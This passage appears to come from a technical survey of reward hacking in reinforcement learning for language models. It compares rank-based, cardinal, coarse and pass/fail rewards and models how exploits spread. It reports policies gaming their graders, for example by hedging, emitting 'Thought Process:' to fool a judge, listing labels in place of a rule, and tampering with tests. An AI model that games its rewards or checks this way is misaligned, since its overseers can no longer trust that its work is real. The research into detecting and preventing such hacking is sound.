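Such failures were rare in their tests of 13 real reward models on five tasks, which used up to n = 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all involved writing Python programs. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. With Starling-7B, picking the top-scoring program was worse than picking one at random, by 16.5 points at n = 32. Ranking accuracy predicted very well where a limit on n would help, while the spread of the top scores predicted it no better than chance.

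*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) argued that an agent can exploit ordinal rewards only if their order is wrong, and that a wrong order would be easier to fix than wrong numbers. This is plausible when designers rank a handful of outcomes by hand. But a reward model ranks every possible text, and designers may not know which texts it ranks too high.

### Group Ordinal Policy Optimization

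Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, apply the same idea to training. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, replaces GRPO's normalized rewards with evenly spaced advantages. In a group of G responses, where rank 1 is the highest reward,

advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1).

The top response always gets 2 and the bottom one −2. Suppose a group contains seven honest answers with rewards from 0 to 6, which reflect their true quality, and an exploit. The table compares the two methods when the exploit earns 50 points and when it earns 6.01:

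| Response | GRPO, exploit earns 50 | GRPO, exploit earns 6.01 | GOPO, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reward 0 | −0.53 | −1.49 | −2.00 |
| Honest, reward 1 | −0.47 | −1.05 | −1.43 |
| Honest, reward 2 | −0.41 | −0.61 | −0.86 |
| Honest, reward 3 | −0.35 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Honest, reward 4 | −0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Honest, reward 5 | −0.23 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Honest, reward 6 | −0.17 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
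| Exploit | 2.46 | 1.16 | 2.00 |

When the exploit earns 50, GRPO discourages every honest answer, even the best one. GOPO still encourages the better honest answers and gives the exploit a somewhat smaller advantage. This gap in the exploit's advantage grows with group size. In a group of 64, GRPO can give a lone outlier an advantage of almost 8, while GOPO never gives more than 2.

When the exploit scores only a hundredth of a point above the best honest answer, using only the ranking makes things worse, because GRPO gives the two almost the same advantage while GOPO gives the exploit a clearly larger one. Ranking can also magnify random errors in the scores. With eight responses, each step in rank changes the advantage by 0.57, even if the two scores differ by a thousandth. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, warns that ranking errors within a group can misdirect GRPO's updates,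 and GOPO depends on the order even more than GRPO does.

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt. They trained the models to summarize Reddit posts, chat and follow instructions. GPT-5 compared the two methods' summaries and chat responses after equal numbers of training steps. These are GOPO's win rates, averaged over all the checkpoints and sampling temperatures that Choi and colleagues report:

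| Model | Summarization | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 53% |

Individual results ranged from 46% to 62%. GOPO also had a higher proxy reward throughout training, on both training prompts and new ones. It reached GRPO's best proxy reward in about half as many steps, and its responses were then about as good as GRPO's final ones. The main benefit seems to be speed. On the instruction-following task, the 1.7-billion-parameter model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether responses follow instructions such as avoiding commas.

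### Why ranks can make the update stronger

Some of that speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues prove that, if the noise from different responses is uncorrelated, the expected squared noise in the gradient is proportional to the average squared advantage. GRPO's normalization makes this average 1 (when the standard deviation divides by G). For GOPO, the advantages are a distance d = 4/(G − 1) apart, and G evenly spaced values have a variance of d²(G² − 1)/12. Substituting d gives

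4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)).

The average squared advantage is about 2.2 for a group of four and 1.7 for a group of eight, and it approaches 4/3 as groups get very large. It is higher than GRPO's because the endpoints are 2 and −2. With endpoints of about 1.53 and −1.53, a group of eight would match GRPO's average.

Using only the ranking of rewards can strengthen the update. In a group of eight, GOPO's advantages are typically about 31% larger than GRPO's. With a separate KL penalty, this has roughly the same effect as cutting the KL coefficient by a quarter. Choi and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the reference policy rose faster with GOPO. But they compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, when the GOPO policies had moved further from the reference. Comparing them at the same KL divergence, or increasing GRPO's advantages by 31%, would show how much of the benefit comes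 from using ranks.

The study measured proxy reward, GPT-5's preferences and IFEval scores, but not hacking. The win rates compare GOPO with GRPO rather than with the model before training, so GOPO could win even if both methods had made the model worse. The study also did not look for a point at which true quality starts to fall, which GOPO could reach sooner because it moves the policy faster.

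### Win rates in image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied hacking directly in text-to-image models. When they trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO and a reward model called UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. Another reward model, HPSv2, led to oversaturated colors. Their alternative uses a model that picks the better of two images. Each image's reward is the share of the other seven images in its group that it beats. GRPO then normalizes these win rates as usual.

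If the comparisons are consistent with each other, the win rates in a group of eight are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Normalizing them gives evenly spaced advantages from about −1.4 to 1.4, so the method is close to GOPO, but its advantages have a smaller range.

Training on win rates avoided both kinds of artifact. On a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the model scored 61.3 before training, 58.8 after training with HPSv2, 63.6 with UnifiedReward and 69.5 with win rates. The model trained on win rates also did best on three measures of image quality not used in training.

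Part of the improvement may come from the comparison model, which differs from the models that produced the scores. Wang and colleagues also provide better evidence that using ranks helped. They converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, and this reduced the drift toward dark images.

Their explanation is less convincing. They blame the hacking on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which amplifies tiny differences in score. But win rates amplify tiny differences too, since the best image gets a win rate of 1 however small its lead. They also argue that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one separately. If so, the comparison model helps by getting the order right more often. Win rates also limit the influence of outliers, which could explain why converting the same scores to win rates helped.

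### When the sign of an advantage is unreliable

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacking often results from advantages with the wrong sign, which make training reinforce bad responses. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily the sign of each response's advantage could flip, and gives less weight to responses where it could flip easily.

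If the weights that a reward model applies to a response's hidden state h change by δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the average hidden state in the group. The smallest change in the weights that can flip the sign therefore has length

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error the designers want to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.4. A response with an advantage of 1 and a hidden state 2 units from the average has Δ = 1/2 = 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 0.2. A response with an advantage of 3 and a hidden state 10 units from the average has Δ = 3/10 = 0.3, so its advantage becomes −1. Training then discourages the second response, even though the reward model scored it higher, because its hidden state is so far from the average.

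In practice, the designers choose what fraction of the advantages to reverse, and the program sets ε for each batch to match. Ono and colleagues tested the method against Dr. GRPO, with a stronger model standing in for the true reward. The table shows how often this model preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

| Task | Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
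|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. The largest gain was for Pythia 1B. Its win rate under Dr. GRPO rose to about 56% during training, then fell to 21%. Its best win rate under SignCert-PO was about 62%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline. An independent judge from another model family also preferred the SignCert-PO summaries.

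The method has limits. With a very small KL penalty, the true reward collapsed with or without the method. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summarization, a competing method that discourages unfamiliar responses reached 78.3%. The result also depends heavily on the fraction of advantages reversed. Reversing 10% left Pythia 1B at 20%, while reversing 40% gave the 60% in the table. Ono and colleagues chose the fraction using the true reward, which designers don't normally have, although they tuned the competing methods the same way.

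Although SignCert-PO deals with the signs of advantages, it uses their sizes to estimate which signs are reliable. A simpler version that ignored the hidden states and used only these sizes reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B. In the full method, Ono and colleagues found that responses with low weights mostly had small advantages, while the distance between hidden states varied much less. Small differences between scores are evidently less reliable than large ones. GOPO discards this information by giving near-ties the same advantages as clear wins.

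SignCert-PO may not help with an exploit that has a large lead and an ordinary hidden state, since its Δ would be large. Ono and colleagues also note that one badly overrated response can raise the group's average enough to flip the signs of the other responses' advantages. The 50-point exploit does this under GRPO, and ranking the responses prevents it.

### The case for cardinal feedback

A ranking can't settle trade-offs between small and large improvements. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better style on two others. If the medical fix is worth 100 points and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better overall, but B wins two of the three comparisons.

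No training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the model that its developer prefers. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response on one of them. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so the method would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

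The same problem arises on a single prompt when outcomes are uncertain. Zap and colleagues' algorithm chooses the action that is most likely to give a better outcome than the alternatives. Suppose a treatment cures 99% of patients and kills 1%, while doing nothing leaves every patient ill. The treatment gives the better outcome 99% of the time, so the algorithm chooses it. It would make the same choice if the 1% got a mild rash instead of dying. Zap and colleagues suggest that designers could add a rule to avoid the worst outcomes entirely, but that rule would use more than the ranking.

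Bradley–Terry scores don't solve this problem, because they base the size of an improvement on how consistently people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer, whether the correction removes an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. A reward model could therefore assign the same difference in reward to both improvements.

Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people, who took about 6–10% longer per comparison than when they only chose the better response. Nobody actually paid, so the amounts may be inaccurate. The researchers then changed DPO to fit the stated amounts instead of only the choices.

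In the simplest of three tests, people gave both kinds of feedback on three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The method trained on stated amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In another test, a reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Training on the exact differences between its scores gave a 50% higher average reward than training on the order alone.

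The last test used the real judgments to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

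The new method was somewhat less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on more important differences, as the theory predicts. The gains are modest, and both models were close to chance on the first measure. None of the three tests measured reward hacking, and one relied on a reward model's scores being correct. If those scores had contained errors, training on their exact differences could have taught the policy the errors more effectively too.

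The arguments for GOPO and for cardinal feedback are compatible because the first is about reward-model scores and the second is about people's judgments. Choi and colleagues distrust the gaps between reward-model scores. Whitfill and Slocum do too, and propose asking people how much each difference matters. But a reward model trained on their answers can still overrate responses unlike any that people judged. Designers could weight each prompt by people's judgments of importance, and use only the ranking of the reward model's scores within each prompt. This would limit the effect of an exploit's extreme score without treating a spelling mistake as equal to a medical error, but it would still reinforce an exploit that ranked first.

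## Are pass/fail and coarse scores harder to exploit?

Coarse scores are harder to exploit through small score differences between equally good answers, because those differences disappear once the answers get the same grade. They don't prevent exploits that earn the top grade, and under pass/fail, such an exploit earns the same reward as honest work. Coarse scores also give the policy less to learn from, which is a disadvantage when the finer differences are accurate.

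### Equally good answers with different scores

Many prompts have several equally good answers, but a reward model with continuous scores almost never gives two of them the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* argues that this is a weakness, because the policy can learn whatever separates the higher-scoring answers from the lower-scoring ones. One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has a correct answer for each event at the tennis tournament. These are the scores that Skywork V1, a public reward model, gave to seven possible answers:

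| Answer | Event won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

Farah, a correct answer, scored lower than Sock, a wrong one. The spread in scores among the correct answers is a bigger problem. If a GRPO group consisted of Djokovic, Strýcová, Cabal and Farah, their advantages would be about 0.87, 0.83, −0.64 and −1.06. Training would discourage two correct answers and reinforce whatever feature of the text raised the other two scores.

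The paper measures the two kinds of failure separately. For a tolerance ε, below which a difference in score counts as a tie,

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good).

The full example has six correct answers and two wrong ones, which make 12 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 put the correct answer clearly ahead in 10 of those pairs, so its discriminative ability was 83%. It treated at most a quarter of the pairs of equally good answers as ties. Most reward model benchmarks assume that one response in each comparison is better, so they measure only discriminative ability.

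### What a threshold can fix

The paper's theory covers prompts where a response is either good or bad. It assumes that

reward = s × quality + constant + noise,

where quality is 0 or 1 and the noise is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The noise is never large enough to lift a bad response above a good one, so the reward model ranks every good response above every bad one. But two good responses always get different scores, so specificity is zero without a tolerance.

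A tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. With ε measured in units of s, specificity is ε(2 − ε) and discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2. Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where it equals 5/6 (about 83%). Both measures reach 100% if the designers instead use a threshold, giving 1 to every response that scores above the midpoint between the two groups and 0 to every other response.

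This perfect result depends on the limit on the noise. The paper also analyzes normally distributed noise, which has no limit. Suppose the average scores of good and bad responses are two standard deviations apart. The raw scores put a good response above a bad one 92% of the time and below it 8% of the time. With a threshold at the midpoint, the good response scores higher 71% of the time, ties 27% of the time and scores lower 2.5% of the time. The threshold turns most of the wrong orderings into ties, but also many of the correct ones. Among equally good responses, it gives different scores to 27% of pairs, whereas the raw scores differ for all of them.

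Neither kind of noise describes an exploit well, because an exploit is a response with an unusually large error, and training selects for it. In the three-response example, the poor, good and exploiting answers score 0, 1 and 3. The exploit's true quality is 0, so its error is 3 points, while the theory assumes errors of at most half a point. A threshold of 0.5 gives the good answer and the exploit the same reward, as a cap of 1 would. A threshold of 2 would reward only the exploit. Rounding to whole numbers would leave all three scores unchanged.

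### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

Designers don't know where the thresholds should be, so the paper estimates them from the reward model's uncertainty. The program scores each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time (a technique called dropout). The variation between these scores gives a standard deviation σ for each response. If μ is a response's score and the errors are normal and independent, the probability that two responses truly score within Δ of each other is

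Φ((Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂)) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)) − Φ((−Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂)) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program merges responses into clusters, provided that this probability exceeds a limit p* for every pair in a cluster. It then ranks the clusters by average score and gives their members whole-number rewards in that order.

For Skywork V1, the researchers used Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. If every Wimbledon score had a standard deviation of 2, answers up to about 7.6 points apart could share a cluster. The seven answers would form two clusters, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the higher one and Cabal, Farah and the two wrong answers in the lower one. Wrong answers would no longer score higher than correct ones, but Cabal and Farah would score no higher than the wrong answers.

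Exact ties are especially useful under GRPO, because its normalization would otherwise amplify small score differences within a cluster. But two responses with almost the same score can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, which turns the small difference between them into a whole grade.

The researchers tested the method on a part of RewardBench 2 where prompts have several correct answers. They counted scores as tied if they differed by less than 10% of the spread for the prompt:

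| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The average of the two measures rose for all four models. The drawback of clustering is clearer on a stricter test, which measures how often a model scores every correct answer above every wrong one. Clustering the raw scores reduced this from 99% of prompts to 74.5% for Skywork V1, and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM.

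### The hedging experiment

To test whether coarse rewards reduce hacking, the researchers built reward models with a known flaw. They collected responses to prompts whose instructions a program can check. Most of the training comparisons paired a response that followed the instructions with one that didn't. The rest paired two equally correct responses and favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". These hedging comparisons made up 10% of the training data for one reward model and 20% for another.

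They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model, with three runs per setting. With raw scores, the policy first got better at following instructions and then got worse. In the 20% setting it also hedged heavily. By step 112, its answer to a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of had "possibly" scattered through it. With clustered rewards, the policy settled on "I am a Casino" by step 64. It still hedged somewhat more than before training, but it kept its ability to follow instructions.

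Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well in the 10% setting but failed badly in the 20% setting. The paper suggests that clipping can remove the reward for correctness instead of the reward for the exploit. For example, suppose most responses are correct and score 4 if they sound confident and 5 if they hedge, while a few wrong ones score 0. Clipping the lowest scores could raise the wrong responses to 4, so only hedging would earn extra reward. Clustering would more likely keep the large gap between 0 and 4 and remove the small one between 4 and 5.

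### Tests with public reward models

The researchers also used GRPO to train the same Llama model on 60,000 ordinary prompts with each of the four public reward models. They used two KL coefficients and tested the trained models on three math and instruction-following benchmarks, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering improved the score by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and worsened it by that much in none.

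A significance threshold of one standard deviation across three runs is a low bar for an improvement, and it can hide a serious failure. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, accuracy on the MATH benchmark averaged 51.6% with raw rewards and 33.4% with clustered ones. One of the three clustered runs had failed, which made the standard deviation 28.3 points, so the drop didn't count as significant. The failed policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Some policies trained on raw rewards did this too, so clustering may not have caused it.

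Some of the improvements from clustering were only smaller losses. With GRM and the weaker penalty, training lowered MATH accuracy from 47.2% to 39.5% with raw rewards and to 45.9% with clustered ones. Clustering seems to have prevented most of the damage from a poor reward without making the reward a good one. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show how much of the damage came from hacking.

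### Yes/no judges

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used yes/no rewards to train a 32-billion-parameter model for emotionally supportive conversation. The first reward was 1 if a judge model classified the reply as written by a human, and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 if another judge rated the reply more empathetic than a reference reply.

When a general-purpose language model was the first judge, the policy hacked it severely. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange text that was clearly not written by a human. Zhang and colleagues collected these replies as a test set, and GPT-5 classified only 28% of them correctly.

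They then trained their own judges. One that saw only the reply classified 91% of the strange replies correctly, but reinforcement learning with it led to severe hacking of a different kind, in which the policy wrote natural-sounding sentences that made little logical sense. A judge that also saw the conversation classified only 31% of the strange replies correctly, yet it was the only one they found usable for training. Both judges gave yes/no rewards, so the difference came from what each could check. A judge's accuracy on old exploits also poorly predicted whether the policy would find new ones.

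A finer reward helped when the empathy judge itself was trained by reinforcement learning. With a pass/fail reward for reaching the right verdict, the training reward soon leveled off and performance on new examples then declined. The judge had learned to rely on superficial features of style. Multiplying the reward by a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning kept performance improving. The pass/fail reward had not measured reasoning quality at all, so the improvement may not have come from the finer scale.

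### Why pass/fail rewards are still hackable

Even a simple pass/fail rule may be easy to hack. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus for answering a question about an image correctly and calling at least one image tool, such as zoom. The model called tools more, but it often wrote its answer before using them.

The general problem is that a pass/fail reward depends only on how often the policy passes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a verifier (a program that accepts or rejects each response) that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If the policy gives correct responses with probability G and hacks with probability H, its average reward is

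p = G + H.

A policy with G = 0.9 and H = 0 gets the same reward as one with G = 0 and H = 0.9. Correct responses and hacks can therefore both become more common, or hacks can replace correct responses without lowering the reward.

Because correct responses and hacks earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty makes both more common by the same factor. Without a penalty, every mix of accepted responses earns the same reward once p reaches 1, so the policy's final mix depends on the path of training.

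Moya and colleagues work out this path for exact gradients and no penalty. Let q = H/p be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let v_G, v_H and v_N be the gradients of the log probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses, so each points in the direction that makes its group more likely. The gradient of the average reward is then

p(1 − p) × [v_G − v_N + q(v_H − v_G)].

Hacks gain on correct responses if this gradient points toward v_H − v_G, so the hacked share grows exactly when

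(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks supply more of the reward that drives training when they are more common. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses.

In the simplest case, the policy has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own logit. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows if q is above one half. Suppose the policy starts with a 15% chance of the correct response and a 25% chance of the hack. Following the gradient gives these probabilities:

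| Accepted | Correct | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 25% |
| 67% | 22% | 45% |
| 81% | 23% | 58% |
| 94% | 20% | 74% |
| 98% | 13% | 85% |
| 99.8% | 7% | 93% |

At first, both kinds of accepted response replace rejected ones. When few rejected responses are left, the hack starts to replace the correct response. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the last two columns would swap too, and training would end with almost all responses correct, even though the rewards would be the same.

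Real policies share parameters between responses, so hacks can also become common even if they start out rare. Suppose a single parameter controls how long the answers are. If correct answers are typically longer than rejected ones, and hacks are longer still, training favors longer answers and so increases the share of hacks, however small it was.

Moya and colleagues found similar patterns in simulations. When hacks started as 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose along with the reward. When they started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to a set of rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new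 prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included many hacks, so this result doesn't show how often a model would discover a hack unaided.

They also prove that the training record can't reveal the problem, because the same prompts, responses and verdicts would occur whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were hacks. More information about correctness is needed, but a modest amount may be enough. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of responses to new prompts were correct.

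### Random errors and exploitable ones

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue that how often a verifier makes mistakes matters less than whether the policy can cause them. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still earn more. In one study they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of math questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

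Errors that the policy can trigger are much more harmful. Some language models used as judges approve a response containing only a colon. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another, 5 of 10 runs with a yes/no judge collapsed on math problems, mostly into empty responses.

Programs that check answers exactly can also have gaps. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the answer labeled the given examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule. A finer score wouldn't have fixed this unless it also tested the rule on new examples.

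### What a threshold throws away

Coarse rewards have a clear cost when the original score is accurate. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score was the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't touch. They compared this continuous reward with pass/fail versions, using a training method that works the same way for both. The table gives the approximate share of images on which the model's box scored above each level:

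| Reward used in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Continuous | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each pass/fail reward worked as well as the continuous one at its own threshold but much worse at stricter ones. A box that scored 0.51 earned the same reward as a perfect one, so training didn't push the policy to improve it. More samples per image didn't solve this, because every box above the threshold still earned the same reward. The continuous score directly measured the goal here, so even small differences in it were worth learning. With a reward model, small differences between high scores may not be worth learning.

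A strict threshold can also make rewards too rare to learn from. Dong and colleagues trained a model to mark points and lines on charts before answering questions about them. Their pass/fail reward required a mark within 10 pixels of the right place. The continuous version fell steadily with distance and, for a vertical line, reached zero at a quarter of the image's width. On an image 768 pixels wide, a vertical line 50 pixels off would earn 0 under the pass/fail reward and 0.74 under the continuous one.

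Training used GRPO with 16 attempts per question. If each attempt had a 1% chance of landing within 10 pixels, all 16 would miss 85% of the time, and the group would provide no signal about where to draw. With the pass/fail reward, the model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per question and had 37.9% accuracy on a chart benchmark, compared with 0.64 times and 39.1% with the continuous reward.

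The difference in accuracy is small. Besides being less coarse, the continuous reward accepted much larger errors, so a pass/fail reward with a wider tolerance might have worked nearly as well at the start. The box experiment suggests that the model would then have stopped improving once its marks were close enough to pass.

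## Does a bigger payoff for an exploit bring hacking sooner?

A bigger payoff can bring hacking sooner, but only after the policy has produced the exploit. In the most direct test so far, raising the payoff made hacking start earlier for one exploit and made little difference for another. The timing also depends heavily on how often the policy already produces the exploit and how much reward it can earn without hacking.

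### Finding an exploit

If a policy produces an exploit with probability p, the probability of seeing it at least once in G responses is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

If each response has a 0.1% chance of using the exploit, a group of 16 responses has about a 1.6% chance of including it. But a training step usually covers many prompts. With 16 prompts and 16 responses to each, the chance is 23% per step if the exploit works on every prompt, so the policy would first produce it after four or five steps on average. The size of the reward doesn't affect these probabilities, so an exploit worth 1,000 points is as hard to find as one worth a single point.

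### How an exploit spreads

Once the policy has produced the exploit, the payoff matters. Suppose each response has its own logit z, and its probability is proportional to exp(z). Suppose also that training raises each logit at a rate equal to that response's reward. The logarithm of a response's probability is

log p = z − log(sum of exp(z) over all responses).

The first term grows at the rate of the response's reward, r. The second grows at the rate of the policy's mean reward, because each response contributes to it in proportion to its probability. Subtracting one from the other gives the growth rate of log p, and multiplying by p gives

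dp/dt = p × (r − mean reward).

An exploit therefore spreads at a rate proportional to both its current frequency and its advantage. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this rule from natural gradient ascent, a method that corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had connected that method to the replicator equation, which describes how types that do better than average spread through an evolving population.

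If all other responses earn h on average, and h stays constant, the exploit reaches a probability of 50% at time

log((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (r − h),

where p₀ is its starting probability. With p₀ = 0.001 and h = 0.1, an exploit worth 1 point takes 7.7 units of time, and one worth 2 points takes 3.6. Making the 1-point exploit ten times more common at the start would shorten the time only to 5.1. If the other responses earn 0.8 on average, the 1-point exploit takes 34.5 units, since it hardly beats them.

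The rule leaves out the KL penalty, random sampling, and the parameters that responses share in a real network. It also makes rare exploits spread too fast, because it omits their slow start under ordinary gradient ascent. In the three-response example, the exploit overtakes the good answer at time 1.83 under the rule, instead of almost 100. The rule is useful for seeing whether each factor brings hacking sooner or later, but not for predicting the step at which hacking begins.

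### Why scarce honest reward helps an exploit

An exploit's advantage depends on what the other responses earn. Several of the coding experiments below give 0.5 points for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, usually with 16 responses to each problem. Suppose one of the 16 responses tampers with the tests, some are correct, and the rest compile but fail. The table gives the exploit's advantage:

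| Correct responses | Exploit earns 3.5, mean subtracted | Exploit earns 3.5, full GRPO | Exploit earns 6.5, full GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.81 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.68 | 2.80 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 2.28 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.18 |

Correct responses raise the mean reward, so the exploit stands out less. GRPO sharpens the contrast by dividing by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the general formula for pass/fail rewards from an unreliable grader, in which the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the reward.

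Under GRPO, a bigger payoff adds most on problems that the policy can already solve, as the last column shows. If 11 responses are correct, raising the exploit's reward from 3.5 to 6.5 almost quadruples its advantage. If no response is correct, the same increase makes no difference, because the division cancels it. On very hard problems, any exploit that works therefore gets the largest possible advantage.

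Under the simple growth rule, if an exploit earns the same reward as a correct response, the ratio between the two stays fixed during training. If correct responses start at 10% and the exploit at 0.1%, training ends with about 99% correct responses and 1% exploits. But if correct responses start at 0.01% and the exploit still starts at 0.1%, the exploit ends at 91%. Moya and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient ascent doesn't preserve this ratio.

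### CHERRL, an environment with a known exploit

To study hacking under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL. A language model judges each response against a list of criteria, which gives a "clean" score. A second judge checks whether the response has some irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrase. The reward is

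clean score + α × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The clean score isn't perfect, but it differed from human scores by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each, they tried rewarding particular words, a rigid three-part format, warm closing phrases, and self-praise. They dated the onset of hacking to the step when two things were true: the bonus was adding roughly 0.1 to the average reward, and the feature appeared in about 15–30% of the top-scoring responses. These are the results with α = 0.5:

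| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | No hacking | |
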